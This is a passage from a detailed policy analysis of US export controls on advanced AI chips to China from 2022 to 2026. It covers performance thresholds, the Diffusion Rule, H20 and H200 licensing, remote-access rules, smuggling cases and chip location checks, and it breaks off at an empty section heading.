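It also meant that a company could avoid the control by changing whichever feature its customers would miss less. Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in speed on AI calculations but had links limited to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 ran at more than three times the speed limit and still needed no license under the new entry. Engineers could make up for some of the lost link speed by arranging the work so that the chips exchanged less data. A year later BIS said it had learned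 that some uncontrolled chips were "nearly comparable" to controlled ones for training AI models.

### The 2023 test: performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test, as it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now counted as advanced, however slow its links, including the A800 and H800.

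A speed limit on its own would have left another way around. Suppose a designer divides the H100 into four small chips, each with a quarter of the speed. Each has a TPP of about 3,960, so none reaches 4,800, and a buyer could simply wire four of them together. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / die area.

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The rule measures its area in square millimeters and counts only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,800 / 814, or about 19.4. Each of the four small chips also has a density of 19.4, because its speed and area are both a quarter of the H100's.

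The rule sorts chips for data centers as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | To export to China, the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | To notify BIS first |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | To notify BIS first |

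After a notification, BIS has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or requires a license. Military buyers and military uses are not eligible for this route. The buyer's purpose therefore still matters for mid-range chips, as in a capability-based control, but it hardly matters for the fastest ones.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips, fall under the entry only if their TPP is 4,800 or more, whatever their density. At or above that level, the seller must notify BIS. Gupta and colleagues calculate a TPP of about 5,285 for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics processor for gamers. Nvidia responded to the limit with the RTX 4090D, a compliant version for China. Gupta and colleagues also cite reports that Chinese buyers were using the 3090 and 4090 gaming chips for AI work.

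For data centers, Nvidia designed a third chip for China, the H20. Its dense 16-bit speed is about 148 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16, or about 2,370. This is how the five chips compare under the two rules:

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | License for China, 2022 rule | License for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
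| A100 | 4,990 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,990 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 narrowly avoids even the duty to notify. Its TPP is about 1 percent below 2,400, and its density is below 3.2. Nvidia had slowed its chips' links to satisfy the first rule, but the 2023 rule no longer tested link speed, so the H20 has the full link speed of the H100.

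The density limit did make the H20 an inefficient use of silicon. The chip uses the same large die as the H100, with much of its processing circuitry switched off. If Nvidia had put the H20's speed on a die half the size, the density would have been about 5.8 and each new order would have required a notification. Chinese customers could get more computing power by buying more H20s, but each one used as much advanced silicon as an H100 and did 15 percent as much arithmetic.

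BIS also extended the license requirement for the fastest chips to several dozen more countries through which Chinese buyers might get them, generally with a presumption of approval. The chips also needed a license if they were going to a company headquartered in China, wherever it operated.

### Older speed limits that kept rising

The United States had limited exports of fast computers since the Cold War, but it kept raising the limits. In 1996 civilian buyers in China could get machines rated at up to 7,000 million operations per second without a license, while military buyers were limited to 2,000. Ordinary computers soon caught up. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under the controls. By 2002 the limit had risen to 190,000.

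Officials later changed the unit to the "weighted teraflop", based on trillions of operations per second on 64-bit numbers. The limit was 29 when BIS took comments on the 2022 rule, and 70 by the time it published the 2023 rule. One commenter asked how this limit relates to the one for AI chips. BIS replied that the older limit applies to the combined speed of a whole computer and the newer one to a single chip, so a machine can exceed both.

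Officials raised the computer limit because licensing machines that anyone could buy served little purpose. But they kept the AI chip limit at 4,800 and extended the controls to slower chips, even as the fastest chips improved. Nvidia's B200, announced in March 2024, has a TPP of about 36,000, seven and a half times the limit. The fixed limit fits Sullivan's aim, while the older practice of raising the limit was closer to the "sliding scale" he had rejected.

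A fixed limit can last only while China lacks good chips of its own. BIS said it had chosen "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed but did not make, and that it would adjust the controls if this changed. The limits on computers rose because foreign and civilian machines had overtaken them, and the limits on AI chips could rise for the same reason.

### Applying American law to chips made abroad

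American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. US export law normally covers goods that leave the United States, American goods resold abroad, and foreign goods that contain enough controlled American parts. A chip shipped from Taiwan to China may fit none of these categories.

The foreign direct product rule closes this gap. It applies US law to certain foreign-made items because their makers relied on American technology. An item can qualify in two ways:

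- It is the direct product of specified American technology or software, such as a program for designing chips.
- It comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software.

Nearly every advanced chip factory has American machines, so the second way takes in nearly all advanced chips.

The rule has several versions, each limited to certain combinations of items, destinations, buyers or uses, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. In 2022 BIS created one version for advanced chips going to China and another for parts going into Chinese supercomputers, and expanded an older version to cover the 28 listed organizations. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, the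 speed of roughly 1,500 H100s, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a large hall.

Suppose a startup in Shanghai designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 and hires a Taiwanese factory to make it. The factory needs a US license to ship the chips to Shanghai, even though no American company takes part. If the startup used certain American design software, it also needs a US license to send its design to Taiwan. The United States can't inspect every shipment between Taiwan and China, so it relies on the factory to comply. The factory has a strong incentive to do so because it needs American machines, spare parts and software to keep running.

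### The machines behind the chips

A ban on chip sales would achieve much less if Chinese factories could make equivalent chips. The 2022 rule therefore also restricted chipmaking, in three ways:

- A new control list entry covered some of the most advanced manufacturing machines.
- An end-use control covered any item under US export law, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help make chips at an advanced Chinese factory.
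- Americans needed a license to support such a factory, even if they only serviced a foreign machine that US export law did not otherwise cover.

BIS counted a factory as advanced if it made processors at the 14- or 16-nanometer generation or newer, or memory chips beyond set limits. Such factories supply phones, laptops and cars as well as data centers. An end-use control usually targets a weapons program, but this one applies to making modern chips for anybody. A vacuum pump that a Chinese laboratory could import freely would need a license if it were going to a factory that makes phone processors. Officials presume denial for these applications, except those for factories in China owned by American or allied companies, which they judge case by case.

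The equipment controls reach furthest, because one machine can help make chips for many years. BIS expected about 1,600 license applications a year under the chip controls and only about 50 under the new equipment entry, but refusing one machine may deny China far more computing power than refusing one shipment of chips. Refusing a machine also affects far more civilian products.

In October 2023 BIS extended its controls on chipmaking equipment to more types of machines and to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of the most important chipmaking machines, adopted their own controls that year.

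The December 2024 rule extended the controls to 24 more types of machines and three types of software tools, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), and a companion rule added 140 names to the Entity List. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new control list entries and eight revised ones.

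New versions of the foreign direct product rule covered foreign-made machines, including some that contain a chip made with American technology. Machines from Japan, the Netherlands and some other partner countries were exempt. BIS also confirmed that a software key, the code that unlocks a program, falls under the same control as the program. A Chinese company that had already installed American chip design software might therefore need a key exported under license to keep using it.

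The same rule covered high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked in layers and placed beside the processor. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, and this memory delivers data much faster than ordinary memory. The rule's threshold is 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of the stack's area, and HBM3, a common type at the time, delivers more than three times that. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. The control was meant to keep Chinese chip designers from combining a domestic processor with the best foreign memory. Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the processor's limits instead, so Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

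The official reasoning had also changed by this point. In 2022 BIS started from the military uses of advanced chips. By 2024 its starting point was China's wish for an "independent and controllable" chip industry, which it argued the controls had to counter because such an industry would help build a world-class military. By that reasoning, any machine that improves an advanced Chinese factory is a threat, whatever the factory makes. BIS still said the controls were calibrated to avoid significant harm to global supply chains, and they did leave most production of older chips alone.

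### Do the thresholds leak?

Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, think controls based on hardware limits are futile. Each time officials set or lower a limit, Nvidia makes a chip just below it, and Chinese companies use better software to get good results from that chip.

Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. According to its documentation, Tencent trained it on H20s. They also used the published training code to rule out other chips. The code depends on a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia supports only from the A100's generation onward, and a direct link between chips that Nvidia offers only in data-center models. Only a few modern chips meet all three requirements, but they include the A100 and H100 as well as the H20. The claim about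 H20s therefore depends on Tencent's own statement, which is fairly credible because Tencent openly named the restricted A100 in the documentation of another model.

Limits on chip speed do not account for the methods Tencent used to save computing power. Only part of its model is active for each piece of text. Calculating with less precise numbers can make training up to two and a half times faster, and engineers can split a model that is too large for one chip across many.

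But American companies can use the same methods on H100s, so better software does not by itself close the gap between the two sides. It does more to weaken a control meant to deny a military a particular capability, such as recognizing a tank in a photograph, than one meant to preserve a lead. The level of ability the military needs is fixed, so as methods improve, the task requires less hardware, and eventually permitted chips will be enough.

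Gupta and colleagues, citing a hardware news site, also understate the gap when they write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. On the dense 16-bit speeds used here, it offers 15 percent. The table shows how many of each chip a company would need, assuming 90 days of training with chips running at 40 percent of their top speed, a fairly typical rate. The figure for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The figure for Hunyuan-Large is a rough estimate based on its 52 billion active parameters and about 7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text.

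| Training run | Total operations | H100s needed | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 700 | 4,700 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,500 | 43,000 |
| A model ten times larger than GPT-4, by operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | 65,000 | 430,000 |

A company the size of Tencent can manage 4,700 chips, but 430,000 would be much harder. The H20s would also use nearly four times as much electricity for the same work. The gap may be somewhat smaller in practice, because the H20's fast memory helps keep its processor busy. Still, Hunyuan-Large took about a ninth of the computing that GPT-4 needed, so its success does not show that Chinese companies could train the largest models on H20s.

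Belfield argues that limiting scale might work because the most advanced models depend on huge numbers of chips, and many steps in making those chips have only one to three suppliers in the world. By comparison, each item under the international controls on nuclear supplies has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the argument would weaken if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if companies learned to train well with less computing power or with chips spread over many sites.

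Chinese companies also used stockpiles bought before the controls began, smuggled chips, and restricted chips rented through cloud services, according to Gupta and colleagues. BIS put the 2022 controls into force quickly because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up. Smuggling brings in a limited number of chips, and that limit again hurts the largest projects most. The GameGen-X paper, which describes a model that generates video game scenes, reports using just eight H100s. A military laboratory with a similarly small project could probably get that many.

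The limits did least to restrict the use of trained models. A chip running a language model must read the model's active parameters from memory for each token, so speed often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. The permitted H20 has a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. If each chip served one user, a 70-gigabyte model could therefore produce at most 57 tokens per second on an H20 and 48 on an H100. An army that already had a trained model would have lost little by running it on H20s.

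The thresholds thus restricted the largest training projects, which in China belonged mostly to commercial companies, but did much less to limit small military models or the use of models already trained. This made them a poor way to keep AI out of Chinese weapons, but a better way to slow the development of the most capable general models, which might later have military uses.

Gupta and colleagues would rather have the government identify harmful uses, set tests for them, and train models on limited hardware to learn what Chinese developers could achieve. Unlike TPP, this would show officials how much a given chip matters. But it would give them nothing to withhold, and Gupta and colleagues doubt that the United States should or would restrict AI software. The chip controls also have a weakness after a sale. According to Ansari, they rely on someone to check how buyers use the chips, notice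 diversion through other countries, and stop buyers from pooling weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so. Washington did not require licenses for the H20 until April 2025.

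## AI chips, 2025 and 2026: control by country, customer and remote access

Through 2024, American officials controlled AI chips mainly by speed. Over the next two years, they also set rules on how many chips a country could have, which Chinese companies could buy an older model, and who could rent chips located in a third country. They still used total processing performance (TPP), the speed score from the earlier rules, but also added it up across thousands of chips to measure a buyer's computing power.

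### The AI Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement for some countries. It also controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced AI models.

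| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No individual licenses for companies based there |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland | Licenses up to a limit for each country |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial |

The presumption of denial also applied to companies based in the third group wherever they operated, as *Department of Commerce issues export controls on advanced computing chips* explains.

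Each country in the middle group was limited to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Buyers could get more in several ways. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without counting toward the country's limit. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes two standing authorizations that large data center companies could apply for. A "national" authorization let a company install up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. A "universal" authorization let a company from the first group build in many countries, with no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country. American holders of a universal authorization had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

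Earlier limits had applied to each chip, so a buyer could make up for weaker chips by ordering more. A limit on the total prevents this. It also discourages smuggling through third countries, because a country that lets chips leak to China uses up its own allowance. But the rule restricted buyers in dozens of countries that had no connection with the Chinese military, on the theory that the largest AI systems should be built in the United States and a few trusted countries.

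Allies objected to the ranking. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group, and the European Commission argued that selling AI chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's own interest. Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not rely on American ones. The Commission and Microsoft both had an interest in looser rules, but Microsoft had identified a real weakness in the limits, which were meant to last three years even though nobody knew how quickly Chinese companies would have chips to export.

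Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Morrison Foerster, the announcement left companies unsure which parts still applied, because the rule had also restated older BIS guidance. The administration then negotiated with countries individually. In November 2025, for example, it allowed state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each.

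### The H20: a license requirement and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, because buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, the two features in which the H20 equaled or beat the H100. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. The rule still restricted chips by what they could do, and it fit the aim of keeping the largest possible lead.

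In July the administration reversed its policy. Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licenses, and in August President Trump announced that the company would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the United States should sell China enough chips, though not its best ones, to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

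The 15 percent payment was legally doubtful because the 2018 Act forbids fees for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also had no security purpose, since it did not make a dangerous export any safer.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31 to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, citing American proposals to put tracking features in chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

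### The H200: allowed in Washington, limited in Beijing

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

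The terms came in January, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is not. The other conditions concerned the seller and the buyer:

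- The seller had to certify that the exports would not delay orders from American customers.
- For each model, the seller could ship China at most half as much computing power as it had shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory had to test the chips.
- The buyer had to show that it could keep unauthorized users off them.

The chips also had to pass through the United States on their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China. The government charged a 25 percent tariff when they entered the US, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This detour let the government collect money on an import instead of an export.

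The U.S. government approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But on July 14, Kessler told a House committee that only a "trivial" number of chips had shipped.

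By then the main obstacle was China's own import licensing. China approved the first deliveries in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. One hundred thousand H200s is twice the number that the Diffusion Rule's basic limit would have allowed all of Poland over three years.

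Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. At roughly $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000, so either the estimate of 600,000 in Hong Kong is too high or most of those chips were not part of that quarter's sales.

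In early December 2026, American rules still allowed H200 sales to approved Chinese companies and barred Blackwell sales, but Nvidia was shipping neither to China.

### Would older chips keep Chinese buyers dependent?

The argument for selling the H200 to Chinese companies is largely about software. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia chips using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and switching to other chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. If Chinese companies can buy a good American chip, they have less reason to switch to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Huawei then gets fewer orders and less feedback from demanding customers, while Nvidia earns money for research. This argument is close to the "sliding scale" approach that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

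The most direct objection is that a Chinese company can use an H200 as soon as it arrives, to train models that might later serve the military. The company also depends on its supplier less than a fuel buyer does, because the chip runs for years without further deliveries. If Washington stopped new sales, it still couldn't switch off the chips already in China.

The effect of importing H200s also depends on what limits Chinese chipmakers. If they lack customers, imported American chips could hold them back. But if they lack advanced chipmaking machines and memory, which the United States also restricts, they can sell every chip they make, and imported H200s would add to China's computing power without displacing many Chinese chips.

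Beijing's behavior supports part of the theory. Chinese companies wanted the chips, so officials who limited imports presumably believed that unlimited sales would slow the country's own industry. That belief also helps explain why the policy achieved little in 2026, since a government that sees a plan to make its companies dependent can refuse the chips. Chinese buyers had already learned from the sudden H20 license requirement that Washington could cut off supplies.

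### Why renting defeats a control on shipment

A company can train a model on chips that it doesn't own and that are in another country. An engineer in Shanghai can log in to a data center in Malaysia, upload the training data, run the training program and download the finished model. Even a model with a trillion parameters may take up only about a terabyte, which a fast connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Because the chips stay in Malaysia, a license requirement for shipping them to China never applies, but the Chinese company still gets much of the benefit of buying them.

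American law largely permitted this. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The customer, in BIS's view, received a service, and no controlled item had moved.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a license to buy advanced chips, under a requirement dating from November 2023 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). For example, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy a thousand of these chips, but not to rent them from a Malaysian company.

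### The November 2026 rule

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (RIN 0694-AK50), a 132-page interim final rule to close this gap. The rule took effect when the government published it on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence.

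The main provision is an end-use control. A seller needs a license to export advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The control depends on where those companies have their headquarters, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

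"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Tencent would have needed slightly fewer, roughly 700, to train Hunyuan-Large in 90 days. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4 with 750 H100s would take more than two years. The threshold therefore allows small and medium projects but restricts the largest ones.

Data centers that share work and data over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings. An operator also needs a license if it bought the chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Officials judge these license applications case by case.

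Commercial recommendation systems, which choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not consider them the same security threat. The exemption again makes control depend on what the computing is used for, and as usual with such tests, the operator has to know what its tenant is running.

Another provision requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), the reports are monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions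 or lose their standing in the American export control system. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

Exporters, data centers and chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people or companies in embargoed countries. Chip factories already had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they had evidence of a specified kind that it was not. The rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer comes from a country subject to a license requirement. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei.

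Under the rule, data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a license. A data center that continues without one faces "future export restrictions", which could leave it unable to buy new American chips. Pending chip sales have only a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way, although Johnson applies the 90-day period to them.

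The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. It still treated countries differently, but replaced the limits on each country's total with checks on particular customers and a short list of risky destinations.

### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H200s in early 2026 for a data center in Johor, near Singapore. It rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company that is training a language model, and the rest to local banks.

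Before the rule, the company could import the chips without a license, as long as it did not plan to pass them on to a restricted buyer. It could also rent them to the Chinese company, since BIS did not treat renting as an export.

The Chinese tenant's 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, which is above the threshold. The Malaysian company must obtain a license by February 17 or reduce the tenant's share to about 750 chips. A shipment of 1,000 more H200s for the banks would also need a license, because it would be going to Malaysia.

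| Transaction in Malaysia | License before November 19, 2026, as BIS enforced the rules | License now |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 1,000 H200s for local banks | No | Yes |
| An American company imports 1,000 H200s for local banks | No | No, but it must meet the reporting conditions |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary imports 1,000 H200s | Yes | Yes |
| A Malaysian company rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company for training | No | Yes |
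| It rents the Chinese company 500 instead | No | No |
| It rents 1,000 to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No | No |

The Chinese company could still rent 500 chips from each of ten unconnected data centers. These chips would work well for running a trained model, since each data center can serve different users independently, but they would not help much with training one large model, which needs fast links between the chips. Like the earlier chip limits, the rule therefore restricts large training projects more than the use of trained models.

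The law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether an operator must add together the chips used by several Chinese tenants. Morrison Foerster describes computing power provided to "companies" based in embargoed countries, while Wiley Rein refers to "an entity". If the Malaysian company had three unrelated Chinese tenants with 500 chips each, it would need a license under Morrison Foerster's wording but not under Wiley Rein's.

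### The Remote Access Security Act

Chinese companies may also be able to rent chips located in the United States. The November rule applies to exports and to transfers within or between foreign countries, so it appears not to cover a chip that stays in Virginia, even if the customer is in Shanghai.

The Remote Access Security Act would address this by giving BIS explicit power to control foreign customers' use of American chips over a network. It would also give the rules for foreign data centers a stronger legal basis. BIS had told companies for years that renting was not an export, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the November rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal contestable. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but House leaders did not include it among the three chip bills they put in the annual defense bill that December.

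### What is known about smuggling

Smuggling has a different legal status from renting. A smuggler breaks the law by moving chips to a forbidden buyer. Smugglers typically use a shell company to order servers in a permitted country, then send them on.

Courts have confirmed some of this. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China and other forbidden destinations. In related cases, prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use servers that officials said might contain Nvidia chips. The charges did not establish that any chips had reached China.

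Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are much less certain. CNAS researchers estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Ten thousand chips would matter mainly to small laboratories. A total of 140,000 would be enough for several very large projects if the chips were in the same place, but smuggled chips tend to arrive in small batches for many buyers.

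The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect it of passing some of them to China, according to Stan. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion, and no court or agency is known to have found that Megaspeed broke the law.

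Investigators also need to distinguish sending chips to China from renting them to Chinese customers. BIS's earlier opinions would have allowed many such rentals if Megaspeed's chips stayed in Southeast Asia, but exporting the chips to China without a license would have been illegal under the older rules.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require sellers of advanced AI chips to have a way of checking where the chips are, and to report any that appear to have been diverted. Today BIS relies largely on paperwork and visits, so a smuggler can ship servers elsewhere after an inspector has seen them.

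One method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

A reply within 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 400 kilometers from Singapore, which fits a data center in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer. The smuggler could still extract the chip's secret key and put it on a computer in Johor. The smuggler could also disconnect the chip, so officials would have to treat a chip that doesn't reply as suspicious.

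Nvidia has developed optional location software but opposes built-in switches for disabling chips remotely. Location checks may also make American chips harder to sell in China, where the regulator had already cited such proposals when it questioned Nvidia about the H20. The checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because a chip in Johor, Malaysia, would pass even if a company in Shanghai were using it remotely.

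Republican Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills for the defense bill on December 3, 2026, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By December 8, the House version contained the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the measures within days.

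## Controlling military uses and AI models instead of chips

A government worried about military AI can forbid sales for military purposes, or restrict finished AI models that have dangerous abilities, instead of restricting computing in general. In principle, either approach would let a Chinese weather service buy any chips it wants. The United States has tried both. For 18 days in June 2026, it required a license before any foreigner could use two of the world's most capable AI models.

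### Rules about the buyer's purpose

Three American end-use controls matter most for AI:

| Control | What the buyer would do | Goods covered |
|---|---|---|
| Military end use | Make, operate or repair weapons, or otherwise support the armed forces | For China, certain listed types of goods |
| Military-intelligence end use | Support the intelligence or reconnaissance units of a foreign military | Everything under US export law |
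| Supercomputer end use | Build or run a very powerful computer in China, for any purpose | Chips, computers and parts for them |

The supercomputer control depends on use only formally, because it covers a machine for weather forecasting as well as one for designing warheads. The other two are based on capability. They add little control over the fastest AI chips, which already need a license for export to China, but they can cover slower chips and ordinary servers.

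These controls normally apply only if the seller knows about the forbidden use. Being aware that the use is highly probable counts as knowing, as it does under Treasury's investment rule, and officials can infer this awareness when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. A distributor that fills a naval shipyard's order without asking questions can't plead ignorance, but it probably can if the same order comes from a trading company with a plausible civilian business.

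BIS can remove this uncertainty by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export needs a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule.

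On May 13, 2025, as the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on chips used to train AI models. An exporter may need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if it knows that the company will train a model for a customer based in China or another embargoed country, and that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who help with the training may need a license too. BIS also listed warning signs, such as a customer that can't show its data center has enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered.

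The exporter therefore has to know who the cloud company's tenant is, what model the tenant trains and who will eventually use it. Suppose a Chinese company that sells crop-monitoring drones rents 200 H100s in Malaysia and trains a model to recognize vehicles. An army reconnaissance unit buys the model a year later. When the chips were sold and rented out, there was no military use for the exporter or the cloud company to know about.

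The November 2026 rule on remote access removes much of this difficulty for large projects, since the seller only has to know that a Chinese company will get a lot of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by citing the weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation that such power could support, but the seller doesn't have to find evidence of any of them. The drone company's 200 chips are below the rule's threshold, so only the end-use controls could apply to them.

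### Checking after the sale

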